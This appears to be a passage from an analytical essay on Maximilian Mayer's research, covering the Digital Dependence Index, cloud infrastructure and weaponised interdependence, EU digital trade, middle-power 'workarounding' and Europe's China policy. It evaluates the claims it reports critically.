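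Half or more of South Korea's ICT goods trade is with China, compared with about a quarter of Germany's. Yet South Korea's dependence score for China is only 0.33, because it sells China more than it buys. *Digital Autonomy?* leaves open whether the share of trade or the imbalance is the better sign of lost autonomy. The answer probably depends on the threat. If China stopped selling, Germany's imbalance would be the better guide, but if China stopped buying, South Korea would be in much more trouble than its score suggests.

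Mayer and Lu are less cautious about China's own policies, writing that the results arguably vindicate its contested choices, including the Great Firewall and the "Made in China 2025" industrial plan. But they say the index does not show why scores change. Blocking foreign platforms automatically lowers a country's score, whether or not the domestic replacements are good, and the index does not measure the harm censorship does to people who live under it.

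### From dependence to coercion

By 2023 Mayer and Lu were calling European autonomy an illusion. In a German article summarised by CASSIS (2023), they put the US score at 0.46 and judged that most other countries were no better placed than Europe. In *Global structures of digital dependence and the rise of technopoles*, Mayer and Lu (2025) used the index to show high and increasing dependence in hardware, platforms and patents. They call the United States and China "technopoles", states with high technological autonomy on which many others depend, and argue that this position gives both countries great potential to weaponise infrastructure and technology. The 2022 figures only partly support the claim that dependence is increasing, since most countries' distance from the United States grew but the average score did not.

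The claim that dependence creates power rests on weaponised interdependence, an idea developed by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users join where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can spy on the traffic or shut others out. The US National Security Agency spied on traffic at the landing points of undersea cables, and the Trump administration used SWIFT, the messaging network between banks, to cut Iran off from international finance.

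Dependence on a digital service is nearly enough for a government to spy through it, since the target only has to be using the service. Cutting off the service works only if the target also lacks a substitute, so it matters a good deal whether countries can choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

In *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025) studied that choice for cloud computing, where companies and public bodies rent computing power and storage in very large data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly 70% of the world market, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent hold much of the rest. The researchers mapped the six companies' data centres as of October 2023 and tested what explains why a country hosts American or Chinese ones. Countries that import more from the United States host more American centres, and the same holds for China.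 But a country with a history of conflict with either power is much less likely to host that power's centres, even after allowing for the damage that conflict does to trade.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that two rival hubs give governments in third countries a choice they did not have with one, and that these governments' choices shape the network more than pressure from Washington or Beijing does. The data fit this conclusion but do not prove it, because a history of conflict might also keep a company out of a country whose government never made a decision about that company.

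If the conclusion is right, two technopoles are less dangerous to everyone else than one would be. The overall DDI score cannot register this, because a country that splits its business evenly between American and Chinese firms is exactly as "foreign-dependent" as one that buys only American. The single-partner scores can, and for Europe they support Mayer and Lu. With infrastructure dependence of 0.83 or more on the United States and 0.05 or less on China, Europeans had a second supplier mainly in theory. (The index does not cover cloud services as such, so the comparison is loose.)

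A country that switches from Amazon to Alibaba is still exposed, though to a different government. The US Cloud Act of 2018 can give American authorities access to data held by American companies anywhere in the world, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that China's National Intelligence Law is thought to have a similar effect. They consider a complete and lasting loss of cloud services very unlikely, but an accidental fault at one Amazon centre in Virginia in December 2021 stopped banking apps, warehouses and robot vacuum cleaners.

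Mayer and Lu's claim about potential is therefore strongest for surveillance and for American platforms in Europe. Their evidence that countries could be cut off is weaker, because the index does not measure how quickly those countries could replace what they lost.

### Europe's digital trade and DDI 2.0

A one-year partnership with the Vodafone Institute, the telecoms company's European think tank, is supporting an update of the index. The partnership's first product was *Digital trade trap?*, a March 2026 policy brief by the institute and the University of Bonn. Vodafone has an interest in European digital policy, and one of its policy directors used the launch to call for a "coherent trade and industry policy". But the brief's figures come mostly from public sources, so others can check them.

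The brief attributes the European Union's $145 billion surplus in ICT goods and services in 2024 to an "Ireland effect". Ireland accounted for 23% of the world's ICT services exports between 2020 and 2024, more than India and China together, and for 87% of the EU's surplus in such services. American companies with European headquarters in Ireland account for much of this business, and foreign-owned firms created 97% of the value added in the Irish ICT sector in 2021. Without Ireland, the EU had a combined deficit of $350 billion in these goods and services from 2022 to 2024.

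The brief also states that the services surplus alone becomes a deficit without Ireland. This contradicts its own figures, since the other 26 members still account for the remaining 13% of that surplus, and the combined deficit comes from goods.

Excluding Ireland entirely is also a rough correction. It rightly stops counting Google's and Microsoft's sales as European success, but it also removes the wages and taxes these companies pay there. In the university's press release, Mayer said that the deficit "cost Europe over $350 billion", nearly 40% of planned defence spending up to 2030. The comparison is misleading because Europeans received goods and services for the money. The brief acknowledges that a trade deficit is not necessarily a problem, and its argument about who the suppliers are is stronger.

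China is the EU's main supplier of ICT goods. It accounted for $529 billion, or 76%, of the EU's deficit in these goods between 2020 and 2023. European exporters have also come to rely more on imported parts. The foreign share of the value in EU exports of computers, electronics and electrical equipment rose from 48% in 2018 to 53.5% in 2022. The brief therefore warns that subsidies for European high-tech manufacturing may increase dependence on China in the short term, because new factories will need Chinese components.

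The authors recommend an industrial policy that brings more stages of production into Europe. They suggest considering mandatory technology transfer, compulsory joint ventures and support for large European cloud companies. In trade, they would prioritize partners with whom quick progress looks feasible, such as India, South Korea, Japan and Canada. They also want the European Commission to present sovereignty as a goal that countries can share, an approach close to the cooperation among middle powers that Mayer calls "workarounding". These proposals conflict somewhat. European companies long complained about compulsory joint ventures in China, and a government that imposes them will have some trouble presenting itself as an open partner.

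DDI 2.0 extends the index from 23 countries to 51, including many smaller ones in Europe, Africa and Asia, and lists platforms alongside hardware, software and intellectual property. Rogelio Madrueño, Philip Nock, Laura Mahrenbach and Johannes Doerfert have joined Mayer and Lu on the team. In *Digital Dependence Index 2.0*, CASSIS announced the new website for autumn 2026, along with a second brief on patents and connectivity. The March brief contains trade figures but no new index scores. CASSIS also plans a longer study comparing the DDI with other ways of mapping dependence. That comparison may be more valuable than the extra countries, since it could show whether Europe still looks so dependent under a measure that accounts for substitutes.

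## Artificial intelligence, middle powers and Europe's China policy, 2020–2026

Mayer was working on artificial intelligence (AI) before the Digital Dependence Index existed, though the index has no score for AI. He belongs to the German-Chinese core of a network founded in July 2019. According to CASSIS's *Asia-European Consortium on AI Research (AECAIR)*, the network connects researchers with people from industry, government and think tanks. The core also includes the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, the Intellisia Institute in Guangzhou, City University of Hong Kong and a Berlin consultancy represented by Denise Feldner. Feldner edited the volume containing Mayer's chapter on digital orientalism.

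AECAIR's members treat AI as a subject for social science. They met in Guangzhou in autumn 2019 and held online seminars on AI and health policy in the first summer of the pandemic. At their fourth conference, in December 2021, they discussed AI cooperation between Germany and China. CASSIS's *Fourth AECAIR International Conference on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also lists the "realities and fictions" of AI competition between China and the EU as a topic. Gu and Mayer had similarly paired "myth" with "reality" in 2007, when they addressed concerns about oil.

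### Autonomous machines and fast adopters

In 2024 Mayer co-wrote the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Human-Machine Communication* with Caja Thimm, Gabriele Gramelsberger and Frank Piller. Unlike an automated machine, which carries out steps that people fixed beforehand, an autonomous machine has some room to choose. *From automation to autonomy* (Thimm, Gramelsberger and colleagues, 2024) treats autonomy as gradual, relational and attributional. Roughly, this means that a machine can have more or less autonomy, that its autonomy depends on the people and systems around it, and that people partly ascribe autonomy to it.

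The attributional part matters for military drones, one of the applications they mention. If an army says a drone "decided" to fire, this can take blame away from the commander who sent it and the engineers who set its rules. The contents page of *From Automation to Autonomy* (2024) lists a conversation between Thimm and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, under a title saying that no machine "acts outside of relations with humans".

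Thimm and colleagues identify a risk that humans will lose authority as machines become more independent. This is slightly awkward for Mayer, whose dissertation gave up the idea that only a being with intentions can act. If people were never the only ones with agency, it is less obvious what they could lose. On the relational view, a researcher can still ask whose authority shrank and who gained it. The special issue came out of a joint research initiative of Bonn and RWTH Aachen University. The aims of CASSIS's *Autonomy and risk* include recommendations on the security and human rights problems of autonomous weapons, which do not amount to a position on banning them.

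Mayer and Ningjie Zhu wrote about China's use of AI in the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* on 13 June 2025. The title translates roughly as "Act first, refine later: in technology-loving China, AI is spreading at unprecedented speed". It suggests that AI is spreading so quickly because people start using a tool and deal with its faults afterwards.

Later reporting supports the part about enthusiasm. *Americans are busy getting angry and throwing a fit about AI* (Chan, 2026) describes about 50 people waiting outside an internet company's headquarters in Beijing for help installing an AI assistant, and similar scenes in Shenzhen. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) focuses instead on the state. Beijing outlined an "AI+ Initiative" in 2024 to embed AI in every sector of the economy, and the recommendations for the next five-year plan adopted it.

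The political scientist Jeffrey Ding had reached a nearly opposite conclusion in late 2024. His paper *China's AI Implementation Gap* argues that China is much better at inventing new technology than at spreading it through the economy, citing regulatory obstacles and the limited adoption of earlier information technologies. Some of this evidence concerns other technologies, and AI may spread differently. But Ding's argument is about whether places such as factories and hospitals use AI well, and a queue for a personal assistant shows little about that. The word "unprecedented" would also need support from figures for other countries and earlier technologies.

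Elsewhere in his work, Mayer mostly treats AI as something for which countries depend on others. In a 2026 interview, Alice Liu's *Europe Has No China Plan w/ Maximillian Mayer*, he said a declining Europe could lose its territorial integrity and control over its data and AI. AI also appears as a dependency in the research on middle powers.

### From clubs to workarounding

A tech middle power is a state with strong technological capabilities that is not a superpower, such as Germany, India or South Korea. Mayer's main co-author on the subject is Gedaliah Afterman, a former Australian diplomat in Beijing who heads the Asia programme at the Abba Eban Institute in Israel. Their first longer piece, *Do more clubbing*, came out in April 2023 in a series on AI and political decisions. *Do more clubbing* asks how tech middle powers can keep an independent technology policy when Washington and Beijing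 both want them to take sides.

States usually balance, bandwagon or hedge. A state balances when it builds up its own strength or joins others against a power it fears. It bandwagons when it sides with the stronger power, and hedges when it keeps up ties with both sides. Vietnam, for example, has moved closer to the United States on defence while expanding its economic cooperation with China. Mayer and Afterman think that the room for hedging is shrinking. They recommend that states also use minilateralism, which is informal cooperation on specific issues among a small group of states, and join as many of these groups as possible.

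Their best example is the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the United States left in 2017. The other members revised it and put it into force, which suggests that a group can cooperate without a dominant state to lead it. They also cite Nord Stream, Germany's gas pipeline project with Russia, as a warning about relying on deals with a single partner.

At this stage the clubs could include a superpower. Mayer and Afterman present I2U2, a group of India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, as a model of pragmatism. They would even bring China into projects connected with the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. They think minilateral groups work best when they avoid "exclusionary" games.

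By 2026 exclusion had become part of the definition. In June, Mayer, Afterman, Narayanappa Janardhan and Laura Mahrenbach published an edited book with Palgrave and a policy brief with the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy. Janardhan works at the Anwar Gargash Diplomatic Academy in Abu Dhabi, and Mahrenbach is also on the team for the new version of the dependence index. CASSIS's *Workarounding Tech Middle Power Cooperation in a Turbulent World* (2026) lists three trends as the book's background: informal cooperation in small groups, the "Easternization" of science and technology, and the rivalry between the United States and China.

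The Quincy Institute brief *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* defines workarounding as practical, loosely organised cooperation in which states pursue their own interests and leave out superpowers, above all the United States and China. It need not be directed against either of them, and a government can combine it with other strategies, as India did within a few months in 2026. India hedged by joining Pax Silica, an American initiative on semiconductor supply chains, and, a few weeks later, making it easier to buy Chinese technology and for Chinese companies to invest. Its agreements on critical minerals with Germany, Brazil, South Korea and Canada were workarounding.

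### What the dataset counts

The main evidence is a dataset of cooperation among 24 tech middle powers and 32 partner countries from 1990 to July 2025. Mayer and Mahrenbach compiled it with Johannes Doerfert and Mara Nazaretyan, using targeted internet searches between May and July 2025. The dataset includes agreements that involve at least two tech middle powers and neither the United States nor China, but excludes those between the European Union and a single tech middle power.

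They found 186 cases from 2020 onwards. The number rose sharply from around 2021, so the rise cannot be a reaction to Donald Trump's second term alone. Of these cases, 51% crossed sectors, for example by combining digital trade with energy or health, and 42% covered three or more. They take this as a sign of how far technology now reaches into politics. But only about 9% covered exactly two sectors, so agreements tended to be either narrow or very broad. The broad ones may include many joint declarations in which ministers list all the areas they hope to work on.

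The AI agreement that the UAE and France signed in February 2025 is an example of the kind of cooperation the paper describes. The two governments plan large AI data centres in France, investment in both countries' AI industries, semiconductor manufacturing and training for AI specialists. The UAE has capital to invest, and France has engineers and a large supply of nuclear electricity. If they build the planned one-gigawatt campuses, France may have the largest AI infrastructure in Europe. French companies would have an alternative to renting from American cloud providers, and the UAE would have a stake in AI outside the United States.

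The brief suggests that all this could diversify AI supply chains "without involving the US". That is true of the two governments but not of the companies. In May 2025 the Emirati investment firm MGX, the French public bank Bpifrance and the French AI company Mistral announced a campus near Paris with the American chip designer Nvidia, whose chip exports the US government can restrict. The definition of workarounding is based on which states take part, while Mayer's dependence index measures who supplies the technology. By that measure, this workaround still depends on the United States.

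The French case is also a bilateral deal, a form that *Do more clubbing* had warned about. That warning seems less urgent for a country with dozens of such deals, because losing one partner matters less.

The rise in the count is hard to interpret. An agreement enters the dataset when governments announce it, so the UAE–France deal would count even if nobody ever built a data centre. Agreements from the 1990s are probably harder to find online than recent ones, which would exaggerate the growth. And because the team excluded deals with the superpowers, the data can't show whether workarounding makes up a larger share of cooperation than before. If middle powers tripled their agreements both with one another and with Washington and Beijing, the dataset would show a sharp rise even though the share that avoids the superpowers had not changed.

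The authors state plainly that workarounding has an effect. Their best evidence is from the war with Iran, in which the UAE used a South Korean air defence system against Iranian missiles and drones. A weapon that works in a war is better evidence than a signed framework. Their weakest example is the interim agreement on electronic commerce that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) signed in Yaoundé in March 2026. Australia, Japan and Singapore led the talks, and 17 of the 24 tech middle powers signed, but China also signed, and the agreement would not count under the dataset's own rules. It shows that middle powers can lead a negotiation, but they didn't work around Beijing to do it.

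The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore founded in 2020 and which covers AI governance as well as digital trade, may face a similar problem. Responsible Statecraft's *Middle Powers are setting the table* presents it as a flexible alternative to traditional trade regimes and lists Canada, the UAE and Ukraine among the applicants. China applied in 2021. If the agreement succeeds, it will attract the states it was meant to do without, and its members will have to choose between a larger market and their independence. The Quincy Institute brief includes AI rules and standards among the things middle powers can shape together and criticises "zero-sum thinking" in the race for national AI systems, but it does not specify what the rules should require.

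It is also doubtful that middle powers will act together when doing so requires them to give something up. India, which supplies many of the brief's examples, stayed out of the WTO talks on electronic commerce. It also turned to Germany for submarines worth $8 billion instead of buying more from France, so its workaround lost another middle power an order. Japanese and South Korean chip companies are both expanding in India. The brief calls such relationships "coopetition" and reports that the three countries are exploring a partnership to keep the rivalry in check. MIKTA, a group of Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Turkey and Australia, has met since 2013 and produced mostly joint statements.

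The authors concede that middle powers "cannot" escape the power of the United States or China, and that workarounding will not replace alliances or multilateral institutions in the short term. They accept that small groups do little to protect weaker members from stronger ones. They also allow that India and the UAE may have agreed to trade in their own currencies because it is cheaper, in which case the harm to the dollar would be a side effect. They are now researching motives and effects, which cannot be determined by counting agreements. Their remaining claim, that many small agreements add up to more bargaining power, is plausible and could be tested by checking whether states with more workarounds gave way less often under American or Chinese pressure.

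### Europe and China

Mayer's writing on Europe's China policy has become more critical of Beijing since 2018, although its advice has changed less. That year he called for Europe to look beyond stereotypes. In 2019 he and Emilian Kavalski, a political scientist who often writes with him, published an article in The Conversation whose title called fears of Chinese interference in the EU "simplistic and misguided". By June 2024 the two were describing Europe's approach to China as already outdated.

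The *Routledge Handbook on Global China* (2025), whose editors include Mayer, Marina Rudyak and Xin Zhang, belongs to a field that studies China through its activities abroad. Researchers follow companies, migrants and officials, and ask how they and other countries change each other. The editors' epilogue is about "epistemic traps", roughly habits of thought that lead research astray before it starts. Mayer and Zhang had raised a similar objection to accounts of the Belt and Road in which all influence flows outwards from Beijing.

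Nadine Godehardt, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin, has been Mayer's main co-author on Chinese diplomacy. A few days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they argued in a German newspaper that the way to reach Moscow was through Beijing. *China's Claim to a New World Order* (Godehardt and Mayer 2025) gives a much darker account of Beijing's aims. It was prompted by the Shanghai Cooperation Organization summit in Tianjin, where Xi Jinping presented a Global Governance Initiative to more than 20 heads of state. The initiative followed earlier ones on development, security and civilisation, and the paper argues that Europeans can no longer dismiss them as empty concepts.

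They attribute much of China's influence to "convening power", the ability to bring many states together regularly without imposing universal conditions on them. This lets China lead without taking responsibility, for instance for Russia's conduct in Ukraine. China's position on that war affirms every state's sovereignty but also calls for respect for "legitimate security concerns", a phrase that can excuse an attack on a neighbour. Chinese officials present both as parts of a single approach.

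Godehardt and Mayer also find an "imperial" quality in China's policy. They don't mean conquest. They mean relationships between a centre and its peripheries that help to keep the Chinese Communist Party secure and independent. They describe four channels:

- money and infrastructure, such as a proposed development bank and an offer of China's BeiDou satellite navigation
- informal access to political and business elites
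- separate partnerships that give chosen states different privileges
- the spread of Chinese ideas about law and order.

In 2018 Mayer rejected the claim that China was reviving its old tribute system, so his new argument is a noticeable shift. The two positions are compatible, because the new one rests on present-day infrastructure, not on the imperial past. The evidence for it is uneven. A proposed bank and an offer of satellite navigation are evidence of what Beijing would like to control, and a state that uses BeiDou alongside the American GPS may be less dependent than before. The definition also fits the United States fairly well, because Europe relies so much on American platforms. Mayer seems to accept this, since he told Liu that Russia, the United States and, to some extent, China were all behaving in a neo-imperial way.

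The paper recommends that German and European officials below the top level attend summits organised by China, partly to gather information. In October 2025 Mayer criticised the German foreign minister for not making a planned trip to Beijing.

Godehardt and Mayer went further in *Brussels Needs a New Narrative on China-EU Relations* (2026), published in The Diplomat on 25 May. Since 2019, the EU has described China as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival at the same time. According to the article, diplomats now spend much of their time arguing over which of these words is acceptable. Godehardt and Mayer think Brussels underestimates how much Chinese leaders care about respect and a hopeful account of the future. They point to Trump's recent visit to Beijing, after which Xi spoke of "constructive strategic stability" despite a continuing economic conflict. According to CASSIS's summary,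 *Prof. Dr. Maximilian Mayer and Dr. Nadine Godehardt on EU-China relations* (2026), they propose that Europe be tough in private and more constructive in public, and that it open a long-term dialogue, for example by exploring a new framework for free trade talks.

They present this as support for de-risking, the EU's policy of reducing dangerous dependence on China without ending trade. They argue that the policy will lose its effect unless something positive accompanies it. The American example is weaker than they suggest, because a friendly phrase from Xi is not a concession and Trump used tariffs and export controls as well as compliments.

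Advocates of a firmer line point to the results of past policy. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2024) concludes that attempts to open China's market or make it more market-driven have failed, while the EU's strategic dependence has deepened since the pandemic. Oertel (2025), who directs the Asia programme at the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Europe's political stability and ability to defend itself depend on prosperity. She also takes narratives seriously, but she worries about Beijing's story of its own success, which she sees as undermining Europeans' confidence that an open democracy can deliver growth.

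Mayer agrees with more of this than the call for a positive narrative suggests. In the interview with Liu, he said China policy starts at home, with industrial policy and investment, and that Europe cannot negotiate effectively until it is less dependent. He also said the economic friction is structural, because the two economies now compete where they used to complement each other. If so, better language may make disputes easier to manage but will not remove their cause.

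It is also unclear who would tell the new story. ReConnect China (2026), a policy brief from August, points out that Chinese messages come from the state, while European ones come from institutions, member states, companies and independent media. It recommends coordination without uniformity and warns against assuming that the EU just needs to speak with one voice. This approach would suit a broad message about cooperation better than a strategy of being warm in public and tough in private, which is hard to keep up when 27 governments and a free press are all talking.

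The free trade proposal is the hardest part to defend. Godehardt and Mayer themselves wrote in 2025 that when China eases restrictions on European companies, new regulatory hurdles typically follow. Talks could still be useful as a channel and a source of information, even if they produced no treaty. In the last attempt, the EU and China agreed in principle on an investment treaty in December 2020, after seven years of negotiations, but the European Parliament froze it the following May because Beijing had imposed sanctions on some of its members.
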